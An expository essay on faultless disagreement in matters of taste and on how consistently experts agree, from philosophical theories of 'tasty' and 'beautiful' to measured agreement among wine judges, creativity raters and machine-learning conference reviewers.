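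MacFarlane finds it hard to believe that people are overconfident about food because they are bad at detecting tastiness. Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that kind of overconfidence in grammar, where students who scored in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves, on average, at about the sixtieth percentile. But children, MacFarlane argues, learn the word "tasty" from parents who say it when the child enjoys something, and a word learned that way is unlikely to name an obscure property that most people cannot detect.

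This objection is much weaker against realism about quality. Someone can dislike a wine and still wonder whether it is a good one. Lasersohn (2005) similarly says in a note to *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* that people may defer to a connoisseur about "quality", but someone who disliked a wine would hardly call it "tasty" because an expert did. He builds his theory for words like "fun" and "tasty" and leaves open whether it covers "good" and "beautiful".

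Contextualists hold that "tasty", like "local", depends on the speaker. A bar can be local for a speaker in Anchorage and not for one in Savannah. On this account, Olivia means roughly that she prefers Matisse, and Felicity means that she does not. Both are right, but then they don't disagree. Lasersohn imagines a man who says "I'm a doctor" and a woman who answers "No, I'm not a doctor!" Her "no" is out of place because the two statements are compatible. Yet "No, it isn't" is a good answer to "This chili is tasty."

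A contextualist can reply that speakers have a group in mind. Lasersohn tests this with two people on a roller coaster. Mary says the ride is not fun, and John answers that it is. If the question were whether everyone in the group enjoys the ride, John's answer would make no sense, since Mary doesn't. If the question were whether most of the group enjoys it, a survey could settle the matter, but no survey would convince Mary that the ride was fun.

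Contextualism also has trouble with verdicts that people take back. As a child, MacFarlane told his mother that fish sticks were tasty, and he now thinks he was wrong. If he had meant only that he liked them, he would have nothing to take back, because he did like them.

### Expressivism and relativism

The philosopher A. J. Ayer held that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing disapproval, not stating a further fact. Applied to food, this means that calling a dish tasty is like smacking one's lips, which can't be a factual error. But Lasersohn points out that "That's not true!" is a sensible reply to "This is fun!" and a bizarre one to "Whee!" Unlike a cheer, a verdict can also be the conclusion of an argument. If every roller coaster with a loop is fun, and this one has a loop, then this one is fun.

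Charles Stevenson, an American expressivist, argued that a difference in attitude can take the form of an argument. If Lizzie likes Sam and Sal hates him, each can offer reasons meant to change the other's attitude. MacFarlane replies that Sal would still not answer "I like Sam!" with "You're wrong, I hate him."

Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn tried to construct a logic for attitudes. Kölbel argues that if they succeeded, the puzzle would return, because anyone who accepts such a logic should also accept that it is a mistake to judge Matisse better if he isn't. The three-step argument would then work without the word "true".

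Relativists preserve the disagreement by letting the same claim be true for one person and false for another. In much of formal semantics, the content of a sentence is the set of world-time pairs at which it is true, where a world is a complete way things could be. Lasersohn adds a person, so the content of "roller coasters are fun" is a set of triples of world, time and person. If John says that roller coasters are fun and Mary denies it, they contradict each other because no triple belongs to the content of both statements. But each statement is true relative to the person who made it.

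Kölbel, also a relativist, changes the rule about mistakes so that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective. This blocks the first step of the argument. If Matisse is better from Olivia's perspective, Felicity's belief is false from Olivia's perspective, but Felicity is mistaken only if it is false from her own.

The main difficulty for relativism is that two people can assert contradictory contents without disagreeing. Suppose Ann says on Monday that it is raining, and Ben says on Tuesday that it is not. If the content of each sentence doesn't specify the day, Ben has denied what Ann asserted, yet they don't disagree. A relativist has to explain why John and Mary, unlike Ann and Ben, do disagree.

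MacFarlane's solution, in comments on Lasersohn's work, is a "properly relativist" theory in which the truth of a claim depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it, rather than the speaker's taste. Under this theory, the adult MacFarlane assesses his childhood remark by his adult taste, finds it false and withdraws it.

This gives a stronger kind of disagreement, in which the two sides can agree that if one assertion is accurate, the other is not, as MacFarlane explains in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*. His *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman* includes an example of a weaker kind, in which one person proposes going to the movies and another would rather see a ballet. Their wishes conflict, but neither makes the other inaccurate.

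However, the disagreement is then less clearly faultless. Mary's and John's claims are each false by the other's taste, so no one can call both accurate. At most, each can grant that the other followed the rule of judging by one's own taste. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, also argues that relative truth should make some distinctive difference to how people use language. One candidate is that people take back old verdicts, but an adult can just as easily say "I liked fish sticks then" and take nothing back.

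Philosophers disagree about how much the puzzle of faultless disagreement can prove. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* poses a dilemma. Either the appearance of such disagreement is strong evidence against semantic theories, or it matters much less than philosophers have supposed. The choice between contextualism, expressivism and relativism makes little difference to how we interpret a split vote, because all three trace the split to a difference in taste and predict the same votes. Only a realist would insist that one side must be wrong.

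### Concepts that depend on the judge

Kölbel (2016) sets aside the dispute about language and asks when a person applies a concept correctly. He compares two formulas, and adds a third in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement* (2020). In each, C is a concept, o an object and R a response such as pleasure or laughter.

- **Response-dependent:** it is correct to apply C to o if and only if o tends to produce R in normal observers under normal conditions.
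- **Judge-dependent:** it is correct for a person s to apply C to o if and only if o tends to produce R in s under favourable conditions.
- **Ideal-judge:** it is correct for anyone to apply C to o if and only if an ideal judge would tend to have R towards o under favourable conditions.

The response-dependent formula works only if normal observers respond alike. If half of them enjoyed sardines and half did not, nobody could correctly call sardines tasty. The judge-dependent formula removes that requirement, so only the people who enjoy sardines can correctly call them tasty. If everyone happens to respond alike, the two formulas give the same results, as Kölbel thinks they do for colours. Beauty could therefore be judge-dependent even if everyone praised a painting.

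People can still make mistakes when applying judge-dependent concepts. Someone may judge while drunk, or persuade himself that he finds a painting beautiful because an influential critic does. Kölbel calls the second kind of judgement inauthentic, and notes that it is not quite lying because the speaker has convinced himself too.

Kölbel's main evidence concerns what it takes to understand a concept. Parents don't conclude that a child has misunderstood the word "tasty" if she uses it for different foods than they do, but they would if she used it for food that she spat out. Kölbel extends this reasoning to beauty, where it is less convincing. People say things like "This may be beautiful, but I don't appreciate it", which suggests that they are talking about something other than their own delight.

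The ideal-judge formula fits that remark better, but Kölbel has two objections to it. Someone who calls things beautiful whenever they delight her seems to understand the word, even if her verdicts differ from an ideal judge's. And an ideal judge's pleasure in an object gives her no reason to seek it out unless she resembles that judge or wants to. Levinson tried to solve this same problem.

Kölbel is less confident that moral judgements depend on the judge. A person can refuse to call a building beautiful and still grant that someone else is correct to call it beautiful, but the same position sounds very odd when the judgement is that an act is right. Judge-dependence is therefore a poor reason to think that neither judge is mistaken when a verdict rests partly on a moral criterion, such as whether a novel glorifies cruelty.

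The American philosopher David Lewis had already proposed a theory of value with a similar structure in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989 (Lewis, 2009). He defined a value roughly as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A woman who reads only thrillers but wishes she wanted to read Proust may therefore value Proust without enjoying him. This definition captures the difference between liking a thing and judging it good more easily than a formula based on pleasure.

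One of the five questions that Lewis says his definition leaves open is who "we" are. Kölbel notes that Lewis explicitly gives up the assumption that we are all alike towards the end of his paper. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the resulting difficulty nonconvergence. If a value is whatever tends to produce a certain response in us, it is unclear what to say when our responses differ. One option is to count only things to which everyone responds as values, but then one person's indifference to Mozart would deprive his music of value. The alternative is that something can be a value for some people and not for others, which brings Lewis's view close to Kölbel's.

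### Which judges deserve deference

If people should judge by their own responses, it is not obvious why they consult critics. Kölbel distinguishes three ways of being a good judge:

- being right about one's own responses, so that what one calls delicious really does please one under favourable conditions;
- discerning the underlying features that cause people's responses, such as the ingredients of a dish or the technique and period of a painting;
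- having a taste that other people admire.

Someone can have any of these without the others. A taster may identify every ingredient in a dish and still have what most people would call terrible taste.

A judge who is right about her own responses is a useful guide only for people who share them. It would be strange to ask an expert whether vanilla ice cream is tastier than chocolate, because people differ too much over flavours. It would be less strange to ask which of two vanilla ice creams is tastier, because people who like vanilla may respond similarly to different brands.

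An expert's skill at noticing features is useful even to people with different tastes. A diner who prefers traditional cooking shouldn't rely on a lover of molecular cuisine to judge which restaurant's food is tastier, but she can trust him about how a dish was made. Even if he says only that one painter's still lifes are better than another's, she learns that there is probably a difference worth looking for. Deference is best justified for claims about features, because other people can often check them, as the drinkers in Hume's story did when they found the key in the cask.

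People treat someone whose taste they admire as a model to imitate. But they cannot simply decide to enjoy what a critic enjoys, and years of looking and listening may not be enough. Kölbel also suspects that the ranking of tastes depends on who is judging. A person may admire a critic's taste simply because they share it.

He uses admired taste to explain why beauty seems more objective than tastiness. On his account both depend on the judge, but people face more social pressure to have the right taste in art than in ice cream. They choose their company partly by taste and use it to show which class or group they belong to. In a society that expects its members to be delighted by Florence, critics can seem like authorities on beauty even to people who feel no such delight. Following the critics would make those people's judgements more respectable, but no more correct under the judge-dependent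 formula.

Kölbel's 2020 paper applies this idea to Hume's claim that nobody could sensibly rank Ogilby as Milton's equal. A reader who ranks them equally has either misjudged her own responses or has a taste that other people condemn, so she seems mistaken either way. This would explain how a ranking that seems absurd in one century can become respectable in another, as happened with Bunyan and Addison.

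The explanation is a conjecture, and Kölbel offers no data for it. Some of the social pressure may also be justified, because trained people notice more. But the idea can be tested. If critics agree partly because they want to conform, they should agree less in their private verdicts than in their public ones.

### Goodness of a kind and reasons for a verdict

Judges who respond alike and know the same facts can also differ, because calling something "good" often leaves open what it is good as or good for. The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind. "Red" doesn't depend on the kind of thing in this way. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyesight can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. Whether something is good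 or big, however, depends on what kind of thing it is being judged as. A big flea is a small animal, for example, and a good burglar may be a bad neighbour.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson developed this idea in *Normativity* (2008), arguing that some kinds of things have built-in standards. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does, but a person can know what a pebble is and still have no basis for calling one good.

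Some disputes disappear once the judges state their purpose. One editor may think a paragraph is good for a textbook while another thinks it is bad for a magazine, and both can be right. The contextualist explanation is convincing here because the editors would agree that they were answering different questions.

Some disputes remain even when judges agree to assess a piece of writing simply as an essay. An essay can be judged by how well it informs, persuades or entertains, and judges can disagree about how much each of these matters.

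The British philosopher Frank Sibley explained why reasons don't settle such disputes. In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), he argued that no list of plain facts about a work, such as its colours and shapes, guarantees that it is delicate or garish. People have to perceive these qualities for themselves. The same applies to literature. Schellekens Dammann (2016) quotes Sibley on the need to feel a short story's power, mood or uncertainty of tone.

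In *General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics* (1983), Sibley held that qualities critics cite, such as wit and elegance, count in a work's favour unless something else in the work prevents it. Comic scenes are normally a merit, but in a tragedy they may release tension that the play needs. Two critics can therefore agree that a play is funny and that humour is generally a merit, but disagree about whether the jokes improve that play.

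### Three essays and two sets of weights

Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, argues that many values and ways of combining them are plausible, and that we have no reason to expect the truth about value to be simple. He is discussing which states of affairs are good in themselves, but a judge of essays faces the same problem on a smaller scale. The two judges below agree on every score, like the editors who split over accuracy and clarity, but they compare three essays instead of two. The first judge gives clarity a weight of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.3, and both give the remaining weight to originality.

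| Essay | Clarity | Originality | Total, clarity weighted 0.7 | Total, clarity weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The judges disagree about which essay is best but agree about which is worst. To see what happens with other weights, let w be the weight on clarity and 1 − w the weight on originality. The totals are then:

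A = 5 + 4w, B = 9 − 3w, C = 4 + w.

A scores higher than B when w is greater than 4/7 (about 0.57), and lower when w is smaller. C scores 1 + 3w points below A and 5 − 4w points below B. Both gaps are at least one point for every w from 0 to 1, so C comes last under every weighting.

If a large group of experts agree on all six scores but their weights on clarity are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, about 32% will prefer A and 68% will prefer B. Two experts picked at random will agree on the order of A and B only about 56% of the time (0.32² + 0.68²), but they will always agree that C is worst.

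If experts differ mainly in how they weight criteria, they should agree more on single criteria and on bad works than on the order of good works. Scoring a single criterion involves no weighting, and a work that is poor in every respect ranks low whatever the weights are. Good works are often good in different ways, so their order depends on the weights. This is especially true of finalists in a contest, because an essay worse than another on every criterion would probably have been eliminated earlier. Wine judges agree more on bad wines than on good ones, which fits this prediction.

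Hume also expected more disagreement about good works, but only where their merits are nearly equal. Judges who weight the criteria differently can disagree even when neither finds the choice close. The judge who prefers originality puts B almost two points ahead of A, and the other judge puts A almost one point ahead of B.

The prediction about failures covers only works that are poor on every criterion the judges use. An essay that scored 2 for clarity and 10 for originality would total 4.4 with the first judge, below all the others, and 7.6 with the second, ahead of A. The prediction about single criteria also has exceptions because some criteria depend on the judge's response. Two people can notice everything in a comic essay and still disagree about how funny it is. Different weights are the likelier explanation when judges agree on each criterion but disagree about the whole, and different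 responses are likelier when they disagree on one criterion after noticing the same things.

### Works that are on a par

If two essays are judged by a weighted total, either one is better or they are exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can also be "on a par". Suppose an editor thinks neither essay A nor essay B is better, and someone then improves A slightly by rewriting one awkward sentence. If A and B had been exactly equal, the improved A would now be better than B. But the editor may reasonably still think neither is better, in which case A and B were not equal to begin with.

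That might only show that the essays cannot be compared at all. Chang answers this objection with an imaginary, terrible painter called Talentlessi. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so a composer can be compared with a painter. A long line of painters, each slightly more creative than the one before, could run from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that such a small step could never make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart is therefore comparable with Michelangelo, even if neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.

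This resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. The philosopher John Broome holds that "better than" is vague in hard cases, so there may be no definite answer to whether A is better than B. Or one essay may really be better and the editor can't tell which. Either view would also explain why the editor still hesitates after the small improvement.

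The Swedish philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defined two things as being on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. If any weight on clarity from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable, essays A and B are on a par, because A ranks higher under some reasonable weights and B under others. Raising A's clarity score from 9 to 9.2 moves the weight at which their order changes only from 0.57 to 0.56, so both preferences remain reasonable. Essay C is worse than both because it ranks last under every reasonable weight.

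If A and B are on a par, neither order is the right one, so experts can rank them differently without error. A vote would show only which weighting of the criteria was more common among the voters.

### When a difference in weights is a mistake

Some weights are unreasonable, often because they don't suit the purpose of the work. A judge who gave originality a weight of 0.7 in instructions for using a defibrillator would have misunderstood their purpose. A purpose can also determine which work ranks higher without fixing an exact weight. If A and B are meant for a textbook, and every sensible editor gives clarity a weight of at least 0.6, all of them will rank A first. At 0.6, A scores 7.4 and B scores 7.2, and the gap grows as the weight rises.

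The weight a judge gives to a criterion can also be based on a false belief. A teacher may reward length because he thinks longer essays contain more evidence, and he should stop if he checks and finds that they don't. Another teacher may count the same merit twice by scoring "clarity" and "organisation" separately when both scores depend on how easy the essay is to follow.

The weights a judge gives to different criteria can be wrong for him even if they would be reasonable for another judge. A competition judge who accepts the published weights and then uses his own breaks the rules. A reviewer who stresses clarity in strangers' work and originality in his friends' work is inconsistent unless he can give a reason for the difference.

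Other differences in weights involve no mistake. Suppose two editors of a general magazine agree on its purpose, its readers and every score. One gives clarity a weight of 0.5 and prefers B by 7.5 to 7.0. The other gives it 0.6 and prefers A by 7.4 to 7.2. Unless something about the magazine or its readers favours one of these weights, neither editor is mistaken.

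## How well experts repeat themselves and agree with one another

Experts disagree partly because of settled differences, like the one between the two magazine editors, and partly because individual experts are inconsistent. To separate the two causes, researchers give judges the same thing twice without telling them. Wine is convenient for this because an organiser can pour several glasses from one bottle.

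### Wine judges tasting the same bottle

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested judges at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four experts tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. About 10% of them placed all three samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave samples of the same wine ratings ranging from bronze to gold. The awards depended on the wine alone in only about half of the panels.

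The judges repeated their own scores more closely for wines they disliked than for wines they liked. This is plausibly because a gross fault, such as a smell of vinegar, is hard to miss at any tasting. Differences in how judges weight a wine's qualities can explain why they agree with each other about failures, but not this consistency, which concerns one judge scoring the same wine more than once.

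Another large test drew on 15 years of an Australian wine assessment course, attended by 571 people, three-quarters of them winemakers. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, hid duplicate wines among the others and had the tasters score everything out of 20. The tasters knew their consistency was being checked but not which wines were the duplicates. Two-thirds of them showed statistically significant reliability with red wines, but only half did with white wines. Even a weak correlation can be significant, so these tasters were not necessarily very consistent. Most tasters used a wide range of scores, so their consistency didn't come from giving every wine a similar mark.

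Judges also vary a great deal in how closely they agree with their peers. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) compared the ratings of 54 judges who assessed 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with those of others, but he could not distinguish the ratings of about 10% of the judges from random numbers.

Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, followed more than 4,000 wines and found little agreement between whole competitions about which ones deserved gold medals. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold, but 84% of those gold medallists also won no medal at another competition. The number of golds each wine won was consistent with each competition awarding them independently of the others. Chance alone can produce many gold medallists when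 producers enter the same wine repeatedly. If each of five competitions gave gold to a random tenth of its entries, 41% of the wines entered in all five would win at least one (1 − 0.9⁵).

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how competitions award medals. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) compares five large international competitions, which give medals to between 30% and 83% of entries. A score of 90 earns gold at Mundus Vini in Germany and silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain. Different cut-offs could explain why a wine wins gold at one competition and nothing at a stricter one, but not why a gold medal didn't predict a wine's chances elsewhere. If competitions ranked wines in the same order, they would still favour the same wines. Similarity among the entries is a better explanation. Producers pay to enter wines that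 they think can win, so many entries may be close in quality, and Hume would have expected trouble in ranking wines of nearly equal merit.

### Wine and six other fields

Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, compared studies of wine judging with research on medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. The mean correlation between a wine judge's first and second scores was 0.50, while the means in the other six fields ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. Consensus between wine judges averaged 0.34, only slightly below the bottom of the range for the other fields, 0.37 to 0.75. Ashton concluded that there was little support for treating experienced wine judges as experts.

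Reliability was higher than consensus in every field, so experts differ from one another by more than their own inconsistency. A correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904 estimates how much more. Suppose each score is a stable verdict plus a random error. If the stable verdicts correlate at T, and the judges' repeat scores correlate at R and S, the observed consensus C will be

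C = T × √(R × S), so T = C / √(R × S).

When the judges are equally reliable, this becomes T = C / R, where C is consensus and R is reliability. We can also use C and R to split the variation in one judge's scores into three parts. C is the part he shares with other judges, R − C is consistent but particular to him, and 1 − R is error. The table applies this to studies that measured both reliability and consensus.

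| Field | Consensus | Reliability | Corrected consensus | Shared | Stable but individual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Clinical psychology | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Meteorology | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 77% | 12% | 11% |

After the correction, wine judges agree with each other slightly more than clinical psychologists do, and both groups agree much less than weather forecasters. Even perfectly consistent wine judges would often disagree. But the 32% that is stable and individual includes errors as well as taste. A judge who can't smell cork taint will overrate tainted wines every time, and the calculation includes that error in the 32% along with preferences, such as a liking for sweet wines.

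The wine row uses a single study, whose judges were more reliable than most, at 0.73 against an average of 0.50. Both correlations have to come from the same people and the same items, because each depends on how widely the items vary in quality. The averages would give 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68, but we can't use them because they come from different judges tasting different wines.

The correction also assumes that errors are independent. If a judge recognises a wine and remembers his earlier score, his reliability looks too high and the corrected consensus comes out too low. If the judges talk to each other, both the measured and the corrected consensus come out too high. Repeats within one morning can't reveal the effect of anything that lasts all morning, such as a cold, so the calculation includes that effect in the judge's stable verdict.

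### Why panels look better than their members

Harry Lawless and colleagues found that the average score of a wine panel repeats far better than the scores of the individuals on it. This follows from the arithmetic of averaging. If one judge's repeats correlate at R and different judges correlate at C, then the average of k judges correlates with the same panel's average on a second tasting at

(R + (k − 1)C) / (1 + (k − 1)C).

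Ashton's averages for wine are a correlation of 0.50 between a taster's repeated scores (R) and 0.34 between different tasters' scores (C). With these values, the average scores of a panel of four would correlate at 0.75 if the same panel judged the wines twice, and those of a panel of ten at 0.88. The average scores of two different panels of ten would correlate at 0.84. In practice, Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for red wines, although the gain was less clear for whites.

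But averaging removes personal preferences along with mistakes. The ten-judge average would correlate only 0.53 with one further judge's score, and no panel, however large, could exceed 0.58 (the square root of 0.34). A panel's score can therefore be highly repeatable and still predict any particular expert's opinion of the wine only moderately well.

The same arithmetic applies to the Consensual Assessment Technique, a well-known method of measuring creativity that the American psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982. Experts independently rate each poem, story or picture against the others in its set, with no written criteria or definition of creativity. Researchers check that the ratings agree and then use the average as the measure.

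Experts often agree under these conditions. Thirteen of them rated 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14, and the reliability of the ratings was very high. But researchers usually report the reliability of the panel's average, which rises as they add judges, so this reliability can be high even when individual judges disagree a good deal. If any two of thirteen judges agreed no better than wine judges do, at 0.34, the panel's reliability would still be 0.87.

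Training does seem to matter. When 10 experts and 106 other people rated 205 poems, the non-experts were inconsistent with one another and their ratings did not match the experts'. Kaufman and Baer (2012) point out in *Beyond New and Appropriate* that researchers must therefore decide how much expertise is enough. In *A scattered CAT*, a critical review of the consensual assessment technique, Cseh and Jeffries add that the technique's reliability depends on the procedure researchers choose. Creativity ratings are also relative to the set being rated, so the best poem in a weak class may get the same score as the best poem in a strong one.

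### Two committees for the same papers

Machine learning conferences have to combine judgements of a paper's merits, including rigour, clarity, originality and importance, into a decision to accept or reject it. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, measured how much that decision depends on who makes it. They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees.

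Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In the second experiment, in 2021, the committees did not know which papers were included. The kappas in the table are calculated from the counts.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
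|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Rejected by both, or withdrawn | 101 | 580 |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed more often than they would have by chance, but only by about a third of the possible improvement. For 2021, even that is slightly too high, because the count of agreements includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. If those are excluded, the disagreement rate is 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

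In 2021, each committee reversed about half of the other's acceptances but only 15% of its rejections. The rates differ because most papers get rejected, so even two committees deciding at random would agree on most rejections. Both reversal rates were about a third lower than chance would produce, so they don't show that committees recognise bad papers more easily than good ones.

Better evidence that reviewers disagree about which papers are excellent comes from 2021, when the two sets of committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation. Only three papers were on both lists, and chance would have produced about one. The committees disagreed on these choices only 8% less often than they would have by chance, compared with 35% less often for the ordinary decision to accept. Noise in the scores would cause part of the difference between these figures, since few papers stand far above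 the rest. The committees also had to guess which papers would interest a broad audience, which is a more personal judgement.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the disagreeing committees each other's reviews and asked the senior members what had happened. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers, and most of the explanations fell into three groups:

- the paper was on the borderline and one committee felt more generous;
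- the committees valued the contribution differently, or took a different view of how serious its limitations were;
- one committee had found a problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

These correspond closely to inconsistency, different standards and lack of information. In 48% of the answers to the multiple-choice part of the survey, respondents thought the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. People rarely admit an oversight, so the last figure is probably too low. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions, which is hard to explain by one careless reviewer.

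### How much two reviewers have in common

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a reviewer's score is personal. Their model divides each score into the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so with harshness removed, about half of the remaining variation was shared and half was personal.

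They regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees, but 0.55 is a correlation between averages, which should be higher than one between individuals. If half of each score were shared, the averages of three reviewers on each side should correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies only about 0.29 between two individual reviewers. The model's estimate of what reviewers share may be too high because reviewers on one committee adjust their scores after reading each other's comments, and the estimate includes the resulting agreement as a common view of quality. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, warns of the same bias in his own estimates. With about four reviewers on each side, the 2021 correlation of 0.575 between committees before discussion implies about 0.25 between individuals.

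Other peer-review data give similar figures:

- Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean correlation between reviewers of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17.
- Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, obtained 134,991 reviews of grant applications from four Norwegian funders. The correlation between two reviews of the same application ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.
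- *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes data on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. If one reviewer scored one paper above another, a different reviewer put them in the same order 61% of the time. For scores that follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.34.

Scientists therefore agree about each other's work roughly as well as wine judges agree about wine. As with wine panels, averaging scores makes them more reliable, but reliability improves slowly as reviewers are added. The Norwegian funders had three to five reviewers per application. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the funders would need 8 to 14 to reach a panel reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good".

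Making reviewers equally strict would do little to reduce disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted scores for each reviewer's general harshness, disagreement fell by about 1.5%. Nearly all the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, which might reflect a passing mood, a missed flaw or a settled preference. None of these data sets includes independent repeat reviews by the same person, so nobody can apply Spearman's correction to them.

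### Why the same judges agree less on similar items

Judges can give similar scores and still have a low correlation. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers gave the closest scores of any funder, typically about half a point from the average on a seven-point scale. Yet the correlation between them was the lowest, at 0.18, because the applications had such similar scores that even small differences of opinion were enough to change their order.

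The same thing appears to have happened at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two first-round reviews fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.22 in 2025 and 0.19 in the reviews for 2027. Scores for the same paper were no more spread out in 2025 than in 2023, with a variance of 2.05 compared with 2.27. But the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, because fewer papers received clearly high scores. The ratings can't show whether papers had become more alike or reviewers reluctant to praise.

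In a simulation based on these estimates, new reviewers would accept 56% of the accepted papers again in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. Most of the drop came in the last year, when the number of papers more than doubled to 40,458. That year the conference also had fewer reviews per paper and used a four-point scale instead of a six-point one. In the simulation, these two changes lowered the share far more than the extra noise did.

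Huang used scores from after the discussion and found no robust trend in agreement at ICLR between 2017 and 2025. He estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers throughout that period. His result is compatible with that of Arbuzov and colleagues, who also found no trend in final scores. Reviewers raise many low scores during discussion, so final scores can hide a decline in initial agreement. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely increased agreement between separate committees, and the correlation between them rose from 0.575 to 0.586.

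### Tasks on which experts agree

The differences between Ashton's fields are too large to be explained simply by some professions attracting better judges. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different ones. Researchers on decision-making had mostly studied people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found their judgement poor. Experts did far better than novices in research on thinking, which had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Shanteau argued that competence depends on the task as well as on knowledge, mental skills, personality and strategy.

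The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, proposed two more specific conditions in 2009. The situation has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person needs enough practice and feedback to learn them. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained. A therapist who predicts how a patient will be in five years may never hear what happened.

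These are conditions for accuracy, but they also produce agreement, because forecasters who have learned the same cues make similar forecasts. The corrected figures of 0.87 for meteorology and 0.51 for clinical psychology fit this account, although this compares only two fields, which differ in many other ways.

Wine judges do badly at repeating their own judgements and agreeing with one another, even though the wine in the glass is stable. They lack feedback on their judgements of quality. A taster can learn whether he has identified a grape or a fault correctly, because someone can check the label or send a sample to a laboratory. But the only way to tell him that a wine he gave a gold medal deserved a silver is to report what other tasters thought. Such feedback can lead judges to agree whether or not there is a correct answer.

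If this is right, extra knowledge should not guarantee agreement on overall quality. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists in an application's field disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what they had predicted. Specialists may see more issues on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth assessment disagreed about 6% less than others, so time and effort may help a little. Neither effect is large, and the data come from funders' ordinary decisions, not an experiment.

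### Scoring a judge without an answer key

Employers and competitions have to choose judges even where there is no feedback. One way is to use the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which Weiss and colleagues tested on arithmetic and golf. It measures discrimination by the variance between items and inconsistency by the variance between repeats of the same item. Each variance is a mean square, the sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom.

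Suppose two judges each taste three wines twice. The first gives them 10 and 12, 14 and 16, and 18 and 20. Her variance between wines is 32 and her variance between repeats is 2, so her score, the first divided by the second, is 16. The second judge gives 14 and 15, 15 and 15, and 15 and 14. His variances are 0.17 and 0.33, so he scores 0.5. His repeats differ by at most one point and hers always differ by two, but he scores lower because he hardly distinguishes the wines. Someone who wrote down random numbers would score about 1 over a long series of wines.

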